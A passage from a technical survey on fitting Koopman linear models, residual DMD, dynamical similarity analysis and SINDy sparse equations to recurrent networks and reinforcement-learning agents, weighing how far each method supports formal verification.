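A network often remembers whether a cue pointed left or right by using two attractors, one for each answer. In many recurrent networks, every hidden activation lies between −1 and 1, so the trajectories are automatically bounded. The theorem of Liu and colleagues applies to continuous-time systems without inputs, but the same argument works for a network that updates in discrete steps if its observation stays constant or the state includes the environment. A continuous, finite linear model that covers both memories must then represent them identically, so it cannot be used to check whether the agent obeys a specification that forbids turning right.

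Graded memories are less of a problem. A network might store an angle as a position along a line of rest points. Such a line contains uncountably many rest points, so the theorem does not apply, and linear systems can also have lines of rest points.

For discrete choices, one remedy is to fit a separate linear model in each basin. Kvalheim and Sontag's result guarantees that such a model exists for every stable rest point. But such existence proofs typically rely on the shape of the attractors, and *On Lie-Algebraic Conditions for Finite-Dimensional Koopman Bilinear Embeddings of Control-Affine Systems* (2026) points out that they do not construct the lift. The user must also find the boundary between the basins, and near it the lift can be very sensitive to small changes in the state. In the one-bit example, y = 9,999 at x = 0.01, and moving x by 0.001 changes y by more than 1,700. Worse,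 an observation that changes the agent's choice moves the hidden state across the boundary and out of the model's domain, so the model does not cover the event one most wants to verify.

**Switching models** combine linear laws with a rule for moving from one to another, and researchers have fitted them to the reasoning of language models. But a verifier may have to follow every possible sequence of laws, and two laws over 20 steps already give about a million sequences.

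**Discontinuous lifts** keep a single linear law. For systems with one variable, Liu and colleagues cut the line at its rest points and give each interval its own label v. Within an interval, they replace the state x with a coordinate u, which is v times the travel time from a reference point. Then du/dt = v and dv/dt = 0, which is linear and exact. But computing u requires the solution of the original system, and u diverges as x converges to a rest point. A small measurement error near a rest point can also put the model on the wrong interval. It is hard to see how this helps a verifier.

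### Eigenvalues that do not belong to the system

A fitted matrix with N rows always has N eigenvalues, even if the dictionary suits the system badly. Some of them may not belong to the Koopman operator's spectrum, a problem called *spectral pollution*. This matters because stability proofs based on the matrix rely on its eigenvalues.

The cat map, a textbook chaotic system, is an extreme case. It sends a point (x, y) of the unit square to (2x + y, x + y) and keeps only the fractional parts. In the dictionary cos 2πx, cos 2π(2x + y), cos 2π(5x + 3y), each function becomes the next one after a step. The last becomes cos 2π(13x + 8y), which is uncorrelated with all three over the square, so least squares predicts zero for it. All three eigenvalues of the fitted matrix are 0, so the model predicts that every pattern vanishes within three steps. But the map preserves area, so every pattern actually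 keeps its average size forever.

Colbrook and Townsend (2021), in *Rigorous data-driven computation of spectral properties of Koopman operators for dynamical systems*, introduced residual DMD to detect such errors. For a candidate eigenvalue λ and an observable φ = v₁ψ₁ + … + v_Nψ_N, the method computes

res(λ, φ)² = Σ |φ(x′ₘ) − λ φ(xₘ)|² / Σ |φ(xₘ)|²

where x′ₘ is the recorded successor of state xₘ and, in the simplest version, all transitions have equal weight. Let Ψ_X be the matrix whose rows are the dictionary evaluated at each xₘ, and Ψ_Y the same for each x′ₘ. The numerator is then

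v*[Ψ_Y*Ψ_Y − λ(Ψ_X*Ψ_Y)* − λ̄ Ψ_X*Ψ_Y + |λ|² Ψ_X*Ψ_X]v

Extended DMD uses Ψ_X*Ψ_X and Ψ_X*Ψ_Y. Adding the product Ψ_Y*Ψ_Y captures the part of the next values that lies outside the dictionary's span, and it requires no new data. In the cat-map example, the fitted eigenfunction for λ = 0 is cos 2π(5x + 3y), and its residual is 1, an error of 100%. The same pair would have zero error if checked against the fitted matrix, which is why Colbrook and Townsend insist on measuring residuals against the operator itself.

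The user discards every pair whose residual exceeds a tolerance ε. As the number of samples goes to infinity with the dictionary fixed, each remaining eigenvalue lies in the operator's ε-pseudospectrum, the set of numbers that could enter the spectrum if the operator changed by at most ε. If the operator is *normal*, which roughly means that its eigenfunctions are mutually perpendicular, each remaining eigenvalue is within ε of the true spectrum. The pseudospectrum of a non-normal operator can extend much further, and systems that settle into attractors generally have non-normal operators.

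Filtering out unreliable modes can improve forecasts. Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024), in *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, used residuals to check eigenvalues fitted to monthly maps of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021. Many were spurious, but 17 were reliable. Forecasts that used the error bounds to select modes were more accurate than IceNet, a deep-learning system, at lead times beyond one month.

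The filter removes false eigenvalues but does not find missing ones. *Avoiding spectral pollution for transfer operators using residuals* (Herwig, Colbrook and colleagues, 2025) calls this failure spectral invisibility. It is especially a problem for chaotic systems, which typically have a *continuous spectrum*, a range of frequencies with no corresponding eigenfunctions. The cat map, for example, has no eigenfunctions except constants. Yet for any λ of size 1, a suitable weighted sum of the first N functions in its chain has a residual of √(2/N), which is 0.82 for three functions and 0.1 for 200. Residual DMD therefore has a second algorithm, which scans a grid of λ values and finds the smallest residual the dictionary allows at each. This scan can approximate where a continuous spectrum lies, although no finite list of modes reproduces that spectrum exactly.

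Residuals can also be misleadingly small. Colbrook, Ayton and Szőke (2022), in *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, showed that when the dictionary is as large as the number of samples, the computed residuals can all be zero regardless of the system. They recommend choosing the dictionary on one set of recordings and computing residuals on another. The problem matters for trained agents because their activations can easily outnumber the recorded steps.

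A more basic limitation for verification is that the residual is an average over recorded states. For the earlier system dx/dt = x − x³, sampled every 0.1 time units, let φ be −1 below x = −0.01, +1 above x = 0.01, and a straight ramp in between. This continuous observable separates the two outcomes and is almost an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1. For states spread evenly between −2 and 2, its residual is about 0.004, and making the ramp a hundred times narrower reduces that to 0.0004. But the largest error at a single state stays near 0.095, because each step still moves states on the ramp about 10% further from zero.

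A small residual is compatible with the theorem of Liu and colleagues because the error is concentrated at the boundary between the outcomes, where there are few recorded states and small differences determine what the agent does. This also explains how an approximate eigenfunction can label the two valleys of the Duffing oscillator. A sound guarantee would require bounding the error at every state.

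### Training on residuals, and the limits of learning from data

The dictionary can be trained to make the residuals small. *Residual-Guided Dictionary Learning for Spectrally Accurate Koopman Approximation* (Coote and Colbrook, 2026) does this with small neural networks. The loss is the mean squared residual plus a penalty when the learned observables become nearly redundant, which would make the fitted matrix unstable. On the Duffing oscillator, the normalized one-step error in the lifted coordinates fell from 0.0021 with a fixed polynomial dictionary to 0.00012. On monthly sea-surface temperatures reduced to five variables, it fell from 0.22 to 0.043.

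Their frictionless oscillator shows that a model can forecast accurately without being faithful to the system. A fixed dictionary of 36 functions predicted one step ahead with an error of about 0.005, yet several of its eigenvalues lay inside the unit circle, which implies decay in a system that never loses energy. Training removed these false eigenvalues. For the Duffing oscillator, it greatly reduced their number but did not eliminate them. The three benchmark systems have only two state variables each, so the results are weak evidence about networks with hundreds of hidden units.

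In the sea-ice paper, Colbrook and colleagues also proved that for some ordinary-looking classes of systems, no algorithm can reliably learn the Koopman spectrum from recorded transitions, even with unlimited, perfect data. One such class is the smooth, invertible maps of the interval from 0 to 1 with bounded derivatives. For every deterministic algorithm, this class contains a system on which the algorithm's answers do not converge to the true spectrum as the data grow. No randomized algorithm can guarantee success with a probability above 50%. Similar limits apply to learning finite linear representations, which is what Koopman autoencoders are built to do. *Convergent Methods for Koopman Operators on Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) proves related impossibility results for another space of observables, also assuming exact information without measurement noise.

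Colbrook and colleagues trace the problem to two difficulties. Averages over a trajectory can settle arbitrarily slowly, so an algorithm cannot determine when it has enough data. And if the operator is far from normal, temporary behaviour can look permanent. They remove both difficulties by assuming that the system preserves volume and that the user knows in advance a bound on how far apart one step can move two nearby states. Under these assumptions, their algorithm converges and supplies error bounds. With only one of them, convergence requires two limits in succession, typically infinite data and then an infinite dictionary, and there is no general rule for increasing both together.

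One can compute the bound on nearby states from a trained network's weights, which is impossible for sea ice. But a memory that settles into attractors does not meet the condition that volume be preserved. Colbrook and colleagues can relax that condition for many systems with friction. Their method converged for the damped Duffing oscillator, where extended DMD kept producing false eigenvalues as its dictionary grew.

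## Linear models fitted to recurrent networks and reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers who fit linear models to trained networks have mostly used least squares and evaluated each fit by how well it predicts or reconstructs the recorded states. *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models* (Naiman and Azencot, 2021) did this for two recurrent networks, one that classified film reviews and one that analyzed heartbeats.

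### Film reviews and heartbeats

Naiman and Azencot applied a variant of DMD to the recorded hidden states and left the network's inputs out of the fit. The fitted matrix therefore describes how the hidden state changes on average, and the effect of each particular word becomes part of the fitting error.

The review network had 256 hidden units and classified 87% of test reviews correctly. In a fit to 64 reviews, four eigenvalues had a magnitude above 0.99. A pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks to 1% of its initial strength after log(0.01)/log|λ| steps, which is about 800 words for the fastest-fading of the four. Fewer than 2% of the reviews are that long, so all four patterns can last through almost any review. The first two grew stronger at words like "amazing", and the other two at "mess" and "muddled". Another eigenvector responded to phrases such as "not bad" and "terribly wrong". When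 Naiman and Azencot passed only the first pair's part of the hidden state to the output layer, it gave the same classification for all 64 reviews. The second pair's part gave the opposite classification for all of them.

These patterns only loosely match counts of positive and negative words. In one positive review, the word "good" had no visible effect. The slowness of the patterns may also be partly an artifact of padding. Naiman and Azencot padded every review to 1,000 steps, so nearly all of them included at least 200 steps of constant input, during which the memory may hardly change.

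The heartbeat network compressed a signal of 140 samples into 64 hidden numbers and reconstructed it. Naiman and Azencot kept one pair of eigenvectors at a time and decoded the result. One pair reproduced the dip at the start of a normal beat, another reproduced the middle of the beat, and two more reproduced the peaks near samples 103 and 133. The principal components of the same data did not separate these features. The coordinates here do have a recognizable meaning, but they describe parts of a fixed waveform, whereas an agent's memory has to track changing circumstances.

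When Naiman and Azencot replaced the true hidden states with the linear model's predictions, the classifications matched the network's original ones for over 99% of reviews and over 97% of heartbeats. Each prediction was made just one step ahead from a true state. A single word rarely changes how a long review is classified, so predicting that the hidden state stays the same would probably also give high agreement.

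### Agents observed from outside during training

In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, William Redman fitted models of the form z′ = Az + Bu to agents as they learned three simulated tasks. Here z contains the physical state and its recent history, and u is the action. The fit does not use the network's activations.

The first task was CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-link arm until the free end rises above a line, and in LunarLander, it lands a spacecraft on a marked site.

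| Task | State variables | Possible actions | Epochs of training | Saved every | Delays | Longest trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 2 | 1,000 | 200 epochs | 4 | 200 steps |
| Acrobot | 6 | 3 | 10,000 | 2,000 epochs | 5 | 500 steps |
| LunarLander | 8 | 4 | 50,000 | 10,000 epochs | 5 | 1,000 steps |

For each task, Redman trained 25 agents from different random starts with each of two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and recorded 100 trials from every saved agent. All the fitted models had a mean squared reconstruction error below 0.01.

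Redman summarized each model by the size of the largest eigenvalue of A and the rank of the controllability matrix [B, AB, A²B, …]. The rank counts the independent directions in which a sequence of actions can push the lifted state. Redman divided the rank by its maximum, so a value of 1 means actions can reach every direction.

In CartPole, the PPO agents earned more reward than the A2C agents and had a largest eigenvalue closer to 1. Controllability rose in both groups. The A2C agents' reward was almost flat for the first 1,000 epochs, but late in that period their largest eigenvalue began to fall and their controllability began to rise. Redman therefore trained them for another 1,000 epochs. Their reward started to climb soon after epoch 1,000 and was much higher by epoch 1,600.

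Redman suggests that the two numbers could serve as hidden progress measures, which show learning before the reward does. The idea is useful, but the evidence comes from one algorithm on one task, and Redman tested the pattern on the same agents in which it was first noticed. The reward curve also plots medians. If an agent improves in only a minority of its trials, the median stays the same while the fitted model changes, so a more detailed look at the rewards might have shown the learning just as early.

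The LunarLander results were similar. PPO agents did better, with a smaller maximum eigenvalue and higher controllability. A2C agents improved on both measures early, then stalled.

In Acrobot, the A2C agents' largest eigenvalue dropped quickly as they learned, and they performed best at first. The PPO agents eventually overtook them, with a larger drop in that eigenvalue. Redman describes the better Acrobot agents as less stable, because launching the arm over the line takes a transient burst of motion. For the other two tasks, though, Redman calls a drop in the same eigenvalue an increase in stability, which is the usual meaning for a linear model. A smaller largest eigenvalue accompanied better performance in all three tasks, so "stable" here is an interpretation of the task and gives a verifier no information.

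CartPole's physics do not change during training, so A would be the same at every epoch if it described only how the cart and pole move by themselves. It changes partly because a better agent visits different states, where the linear approximation is different. It can also change because the actions depend on the state, so A can include some of the policy's effect.

### Comparing the dynamics of hidden states

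Two networks can perform the same computation with their units in a different order or their activity rotated in space. In 2023, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, proposed *dynamical similarity analysis* (DSA) to compare networks despite such differences. DSA fits a linear model to delay coordinates of each network's hidden states, then computes

d(A₁, A₂) = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

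where the minimum is over all orthogonal matrices C, which are rotations and reflections. The distance is zero if one matrix is a rotated or reflected copy of the other.

DSA was tested on 240 recurrent networks that had learned to remember the latest pulse, −1 or 1, on each of three channels. Earlier work had shown that such networks store the eight possible memories as stable points arranged like the corners of a cube. Comparing the shapes of the trajectories separated the networks by architecture. The DSA distances, however, were close to zero throughout, and a classifier given them could barely beat chance at guessing the architecture. DSA correctly found that the networks shared the same dynamics, even though no continuous finite linear model can keep eight such memories apart exactly, so a model can evidently be good enough for comparing networks without reproducing their dynamics faithfully.

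*Pixels over Symbols* (2026) applies DSA to the hidden states of models trained on 12 memory tasks. DSA ignores inputs, so two identical networks can look different if they receive different observations. *InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) therefore fits both A and B, with the observation as the input u. It finds the rotation that best aligns the two networks' controllability matrices, then compares the two A matrices (how the memory evolves by itself) and, separately, the two B matrices (how observations enter it).

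Their fitting procedure, subspace identification, estimates a hidden state from past inputs and outputs before running the regression. This helps when the recording covers only some units, because an input can reach the recorded units late, through the unrecorded ones. Huang and colleagues simulated systems with 20 variables, recorded 2 of them, and scored how well the distances grouped systems that shared a matrix (1 is perfect). For B, subspace identification scored 0.83 and ordinary DMD with control scored 0.19. For A, the scores were 0.94 and 0.68.

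Huang and colleagues then trained 15 agents to follow an odour upwind to its source, as flies do. Each agent was a recurrent network that received the wind direction and the local odour concentration and chose a turning rate and a speed. The five best agents found the source in 20% to 65% of 200 trials, and the five worst never found it. Models of rank 50 with 40 delays were fitted to both groups. The input-driven dynamics of the best agents resembled each other and differed clearly from those of the worst, but the intrinsic dynamics did not differ significantly between the groups. The singular values of B also fell more slowly in the best agents, so observations directly affected more dimensions of their memory.

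This finding is more specific than anything a reward curve could show, since it locates the difference in how the agents take in observations. However, some of the variety among the failures could be estimation error, because an agent that keeps losing the plume detects little odour and its data therefore give a poor estimate of odour's effect.

Mai and Clarke (2026), in *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, looked for the same pattern in 100 agents that learned simulated locomotion. The recurrent part of each agent was fixed in advance, and training changed only the policy that read from it. The ten best agents again resembled each other more than the ten worst did. Mai and Clarke also report that the best agents' *intrinsic* dynamics converged, a result not seen in the odour experiment. They trained each agent only once, so luck in training could account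 for some of the differences in reward. Subspace identification failed numerically on their networks, giving distances above a million, so they went back to ordinary DMD with control.

### What a small distance means

Two systems f and g are *conjugate* if some invertible relabelling h of the states turns f into g, so that h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every state x. This defines precisely what it means for two networks to run the same dynamics in different coordinates. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) shows that a DSA distance of zero is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy.

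A two-variable example shows why it is not necessary. Consider the systems

x₁′ = 0.9 x₁ + x₂,  x₂′ = 0.5 x₂

z₁′ = 0.9 z₁,  z₂′ = 0.5 z₂

Setting z₁ = x₁ + 2.5 x₂ and z₂ = x₂ turns the first system into the second exactly, so they are conjugate. But rotating a matrix preserves the sum of its squared entries, which is 2.06 for the first system and 1.06 for the second. The DSA distance between them is therefore at least √2.06 − √1.06, or about 0.41. Ostrow and colleagues note that one can search over all invertible matrices instead, although the result is then no longer a true distance. That search would give zero for these two systems.

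Two systems can have matching Koopman operators even when their dynamics differ. Godara and colleagues compare a system that shifts infinite sequences of two symbols by one place with another that does the same for three symbols. The full Koopman operators of these systems match under an infinite-dimensional version of a rotation. But the first system has 2ⁿ sequences that repeat after n steps and the second has 3ⁿ, so no relabelling of the sequences can make the two systems match.

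They also measured how much this matters. They smoothly distorted the coordinates of simple systems that converge to a point, which leaves the dynamics conjugate. The DSA distance, scaled for the size of the matrices, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8. The distance from their own method, which considers only alignments that come from a relabelling of states, stayed below about 0.08. However, the systems had a single variable, and the method was given a family of relabellings that contained the right one. It's unclear how anyone would supply such a family for a network with hundreds of units.

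InputDSA also aligns systems by rotation, so the same criticism applies. Huang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that other changes of coordinates alter how easily inputs can move the state. That is reasonable for comparing responses to inputs, but it makes the test stricter than conjugacy. A small distance between two agents means that their fitted matrices are similar, but it does not justify transferring a proof from one agent to the other.

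### When the data cannot separate the agent from its environment

Fitting A and B separately runs into an old problem in control engineering. Suppose the environment follows x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) and the agent's action is exactly u = Kx. Then for any matrix M of the right shape,

(A − MK)x + (B + M)u = Ax + Bu + M(u − Kx) = Ax + Bu

because u − Kx is zero at every recorded step. The pair (A − MK, B + M) fits the data as well as the true pair, and more data of the same kind will not help.

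In a one-variable example, let A = 1.2, B = 1 and K = −0.5. Without the agent, the state grows by 20% per step. With the agent, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.5x(k) = 0.7x(k), so the state shrinks by 30% per step. Choosing M = −1 gives a model with A = 0.7 and B = 0, which fits perfectly but describes an environment that is stable on its own and unaffected by the agent. If the agent is switched off when the state is 1, this model predicts a state of 0.03 ten steps later, but the true value is 6.2.

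When several solutions fit the data equally well, the usual formula for DMD with control chooses the one with the smallest entries. Here it gives A = 0.56 and B = −0.28, which makes the environment look stable and the action appear to push in the wrong direction. Knowing the policy is not enough to determine A and B, because with K = −0.5 the data still give only one equation, A − 0.5B = 0.7, for two unknowns. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) notes the same problem in electrical power systems, where identification is not feasible with constant feedback and no outside disturbance.

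A neural policy is rarely an exact linear function of the state, which helps, but a nearly linear policy still leaves the estimates very sensitive to noise. Delay coordinates can make this sensitivity worse, because an action that is not a linear function of the current state may be a linear function of the last few states.

**Random actions** make it possible to estimate A and B separately. If u = Kx + e, with e drawn at random, then in the example x(k+1) = 0.7x(k) + Be(k). We can estimate B from the response to e, then calculate A as 0.7 + 0.5B. The estimates are more precise when e is larger. Suppose random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1 also act on the state, and we record 200 steps. If e has the same standard deviation, the standard error of B is about 0.07. If e is ten times smaller, the standard error is about 0.7 for B and 0.35 for A, so we can hardly distinguish an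 unstable environment with A = 1.2 from a stable one with A = 0.7.

PPO and A2C agents normally sample their actions at random during training, which supplies some of this variation. The variation tends to shrink as an agent grows more certain, and it disappears in recordings where the agent always takes its most likely action. The fit can therefore worsen as the agent improves.

**Probing inputs** are signals that the experimenter adds on purpose. An input is *persistently exciting* if it varies enough that no fixed weighted sum of its successive values is always zero. *Unidentifiability of System Dynamics* (2023) proves that such inputs make the dynamics of a linear system identifiable under standard conditions. Dahdah and Forbes (2023), in *Closed-loop Koopman operator approximation*, point out that it is often impossible to remove the agent and test the environment alone when the system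 is unstable. They use a known controller and the structure of the loop to fit the environment and the closed loop together, and demonstrate this on a real inverted pendulum. However, in a robot experiment in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025), stronger probing inputs drove the robot further from its intended path. For a nonlinear system, that can mean fitting the model to states the agent would never normally visit.

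Models of hidden states have the same problem with the roles exchanged. The observation is now the input, and in a closed loop it depends on the hidden state. According to *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013), most standard subspace algorithms give biased estimates on closed-loop data, although later variants do better. InputDSA uses standard algorithms from this family, and Huang and colleagues list linear feedback among its limitations. The odour-tracking agents were in a closed loop, so their division into intrinsic and input-driven dynamics may have this bias. One can remedy this in a software agent, though not in a power grid, by disconnecting the network from its environment and feeding it random observations or observations recorded from another agent.

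Even well-chosen inputs can leave some of the dynamics undetermined. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider, 2026) defines the *visible subspace* as the span of x₀, B, Ax₀, AB, A²x₀, A²B and so on, where x₀ is the starting state. The trajectory never leaves this subspace. If the recorded states and inputs together vary in every available direction, the data determine B and the action of A within the subspace, but not the action of A outside it. With n variables and a visible subspace of dimension k, n(n − k) of the n² parameters in A remain free. For 16 variables and a 3-dimensional visible subspace, that is 208 of 256. Low-dimensional activity makes a small model attractive, but a verifier that considers starting states outside those dimensions relies on parameters the data did not determine.

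Every tied pair gives the same closed-loop value of 0.7, which is enough to tell whether this agent, with this policy, keeps the system stable. The separate values matter when the policy changes, when someone overrides an action, or when one wants to know whether the stability comes from the agent or the environment.

### From comparison to proof

These methods have been most useful for ranking and comparing agents. In one test on a simulated reaching task, Huang and colleagues replaced the true observations with random numbers, and the distances between the networks' intrinsic dynamics still correlated strongly with the original distances. A badly specified model can therefore still give useful comparisons, provided that its errors are similar across agents. Redman's progress measure only has to change at the right time.

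A proof needs a limit on the model's error at every state, but Redman's reconstruction error of 0.01 is an average over recorded trials. None of these studies derived such a limit or computed a reachable set. They also haven't produced named state variables. For example, no one has identified any of the 50 coordinates in a rank-50 model of the odour trackers as the estimated direction of the source. The review network's eigenvectors came closest, and their labels are based on which words coincide with a rise in their strength.

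## Sparse equations extracted from policies and trained networks

A fitted matrix usually links every variable to every other, which makes its coordinates hard to name. Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced in 2016, instead fits an equation with only a few terms, each a simple function of variables that already have names. People can read the resulting equation and check it directly with a verifier.

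### From readings to an equation

Suppose a controller applies the force u = −2x − 0.5x³, where x is the distance from a target. We do not know this rule, but we have seven slightly noisy readings:

| x | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.1 | −2.4 | −4.8 | −8.0 |

*An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (Li, Larrañaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which here has five steps.

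1. Arrange the readings in a data matrix with one row per reading and one column per variable. In this case there is a single column for x, and the values of u form the target.
2. Choose a library of candidate terms, here 1, x, x² and x³, and evaluate each term at every reading. This gives a matrix Θ with seven rows and four columns. The row for x = 2 is (1, 2, 4, 8).
3. Find the coefficients ξ that minimize ‖u − Θξ‖². Least squares gives u ≈ −0.03 − 2.00x + 0.07x² − 0.53x³.
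4. Remove every term whose coefficient is smaller in size than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the constant and the x² term disappear.
5. Refit the remaining terms, and repeat the last two steps until no more terms disappear. One refit gives u ≈ −2.02x − 0.50x³, which is close to the true rule.

To find a law of motion instead of a control rule, one fits each state variable's rate of change or next value instead of u, and adds any inputs to the library as extra variables. The user chooses the library and the threshold, and either choice can be wrong. For example, a threshold of 0.6 would have removed the cubic term.

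Now suppose the library contains only 1, x and x². Least squares gives

u ≈ 0.37 − 2.54x − 0.73x²

No coefficient falls below 0.1, so all three terms stay. The equation accounts for 98.7% of the variation in the readings, but its errors are about 0.4 at most points, several times larger than the noise. A reader who doesn't know the noise level would not recognize these errors as a warning.

Outside the range of the readings, the equation is much less accurate. At x = −2 the controller applies a force of 8, while the equation gives 2.5. If the force moves x directly, so that dx/dt = u, the true rule brings x back to zero from any starting point. Under the fitted equation, x has rest points at 0.14 and −3.6 and decreases without bound from any starting point below −3.6. A verifier that used this equation would report a failure that the controller does not have. With a different controller,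 a missing term could hide a real failure.

### Noise, overlapping terms and coordinates

Sensors rarely measure rates of change, so researchers have to estimate them from successive readings, which amplifies noise. If the pole-balancer's angle sensor had a random error of 0.01 radians, the velocity computed from two readings 0.02 seconds apart would have an error of about 0.7 radians per second. Smoothing the data helps, and so do versions of SINDy that use integrals instead of derivatives. Predicting the next value avoids the problem because it needs no derivative. Noise matters less for neural networks than for physical machines, since a researcher can record activations exactly and compute a policy's output at any state.

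Overlapping terms are harder to avoid. When two candidate terms rise and fall together across the data, least squares cannot separate their effects. A good controller makes this worse by keeping x near its target. With seven evenly spaced readings from −1 to 2 and a noise level of 0.1, the standard error of the x³ coefficient is about 0.05. If the readings run only from −0.15 to 0.15, the standard error is about 54. Making up for the narrower range would take a million times as many readings. The remedy, as with probing inputs, is to collect data in states that the agent seldom visits.

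The choice of coordinates matters most for networks, because a law that is sparse in one set of coordinates can be dense in another. Li and colleagues give the example of a camera that records a pendulum's horizontal and vertical position. The equation for the angle has one term, but the equations for the two positions are much more complicated. The same thing happens to the earlier example x₁′ = 0.9x₁, x₂′ = 0.5x₂ + 0.3x₁², which has three terms. In the rotated coordinates a = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and b = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, it becomes

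a′ = 0.7a + 0.2b + 0.106a² + 0.212ab + 0.106b²

b′ = 0.2a + 0.7b − 0.106a² − 0.212ab − 0.106b²

This is the same system with ten terms, and a threshold of 0.15 would delete four of them. Ordinary training does not ensure that each hidden unit of a network matches one state variable, so running SINDy on raw activations could easily produce a long equation even if a short one exists.

### Sparse models of environment, reward and policy

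Researchers in reinforcement learning first used SINDy to model the agent's environment. Arora, Castro da Silva and Moss reported in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with SINDy* (2022) that a single run of 30 steps or fewer could be enough to find an environment's equations. Dixit (2025), in *Learning from Less*, fitted a model of Mountain Car, a simple driving task, from 75 interactions. Agents trained in that model needed about 65,000 steps, compared with 100,000 in the original environment.

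In *SINDy-RL for interpretable and efficient model-based reinforcement learning*, Zolman, Lagemann and colleagues (2025) fit three models. One predicts the environment's next state, another predicts the reward, and the third copies the trained policy. They first record interactions under random or other default actions and fit the environment model. They then train a neural policy in this model, which takes much less computation to run than the full simulation. They test the policy in the full simulation, add the new data, refit the model and continue training.

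| Task | Goal | Savings in full-simulation interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Swing-up | Swing a pole on a cart upright and balance it | About 100 times fewer |
| Swimmer | Make a three-segment robot swim as far as possible | 50 times fewer, with a best result nearly 30% better |
| Cylinder | Rotate a cylinder in a flow to reduce its drag | About 20 times fewer |
| Pinball | Rotate three cylinders to steady the flow behind them | Between 10 and 100 times fewer |
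| Airfoil | Use air jets to soften the effect of a gust on a wing | About 14 times fewer |

The savings are measured against PPO trained in the full simulation. They mattered most for the airfoil, where one simulation step takes about 45 seconds on four large graphics processors and one step of the sparse model takes a few milliseconds. Training on the airfoil took 14 hours instead of 185. Results on the cylinder varied widely. After 13,000 interactions, half of the 20 agents had surpassed the best PPO agent, but the bottom quarter performed poorly, partly because an inaccurate early model can give misleading rewards.

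The fitted equations are less transparent than their form suggests. Zolman, Fasel and colleagues (2024), in *SINDy-RL*, an earlier version of the work, give this equation for the velocity v of the cart in the swing-up task, where θ is the pole's angle and u the force:

v′ = 0.998v + 0.063u + 0.032 cos²θ · u + 0.030 sin²θ · u

Since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, the last three terms add up to 0.093u + 0.002 cos²θ · u, which is nearly a single term. Read literally, they would suggest that the force acts on the cart in three ways. The equation also has no term for the pull of the swinging pole on the cart. The exact law is a ratio of two expressions, and this library contains no ratios. The threshold of 0.007 was also risky. Because each step lasts 0.01 seconds, velocity has a coefficient of only 0.010 in the equation for the cart's next position. A slightly higher threshold would have removed that term,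 and the predicted position would not have depended on velocity.

The model was still good enough for training, because each test in the full simulation exposed errors that the next refit could correct. A proof that relies on the model doesn't have this way to correct errors. Zolman and colleagues estimate uncertainty by fitting 20 models to resampled data and measuring how much they differ at each state. This helps find states with too little data, but it is less useful for finding a missing term, since a term absent from the library is absent from all 20 models.

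The reward model is necessary when the agent's sensors do not measure what the reward depends on. The swimmer's reward is the forward velocity of its whole body, but its sensors measure only the velocity of the front segment. In the fitted model, the front segment's velocity was an adequate substitute. For the cylinder, the first reward model was negatively correlated with the true reward, and the correlation became positive only after refitting with more data.

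To copy a policy, Zolman and colleagues run the trained network inside the sparse environment model, record its average action at each state, and fit a polynomial to the results. For the pinball task, the polynomial has 66 terms and the network has over 5,000 parameters. For the swing-up task, the polynomial has 55 terms and the network has 4,674 parameters, and their median rewards differed by about 1%.

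Zolman and colleagues state that the extracted policies "did not end up being sparse", even though the fitting procedure encouraged sparsity. The swing-up policy is a cubic polynomial in five variables with 55 terms, which is every term such a polynomial can have except the constant. It is much smaller than the network and may well be easier to verify, but it is too long to understand at a glance.

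The copy did worst on the cylinder, where it reduced drag by 3.7%, compared with 8.7% for the network. The network had learned to switch abruptly between turning the cylinder as hard as possible in one direction and in the other, and a low-degree polynomial cannot change that fast. For example, the best cubic approximation to a switch from −1 to 1 at x = 0, over the range from −1 to 1, is 2.81x − 2.19x³, which gives 0.28 instead of 1 at x = 0.1. Small errors like these also accumulate, because they take the copy into states where it has little training data. Many controllers have hard limits on their actions, so this weakness is likely to affect other tasks too.

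In other cases, the polynomial copy outperformed the original network. Zolman and colleagues trained pinball agents at one flow speed and tested them at higher speeds, where the flow becomes chaotic. The polynomial earned more reward there than the network. When a swing-up network had trained for too long and become unstable near the balance point, its polynomial copy performed about 20% better. This improves control, but it also means the copy and the network behave differently, so proving that the polynomial is stable would not prove that the network is. One solution is to discard the network and use the polynomial as the controller, which removes the need to bound the difference between them.

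The method imitates the policy's input-output behavior without using its hidden state. These networks have no memory, so each action depends only on the current observation. A polynomial in the current angle could not copy the recurrent pole-balancer, which has to combine successive angles. Copying that policy would require adding past observations to the library or finding variables that summarize its memory.

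### Learning coordinates and equations together

An autoencoder can search for suitable coordinates while SINDy fits the equations. Wolf, Botteghi and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Efficient Data-Driven Discovery and Control of Distributed Systems*, build on a 2019 method by Champion and colleagues. The design is that of a Koopman autoencoder, with an encoder φ from the state x to a few coordinates z and a decoder ψ back to x, but sparse equations replace the matrix. Training adjusts both networks and the coefficients Ξ to minimize

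‖x − ψ(z)‖² + λ₁‖ẋ − ∇ψ(z) Θ(z)Ξ‖² + λ₂‖ż − Θ(z)Ξ‖² + λ₃‖Ξ‖₁

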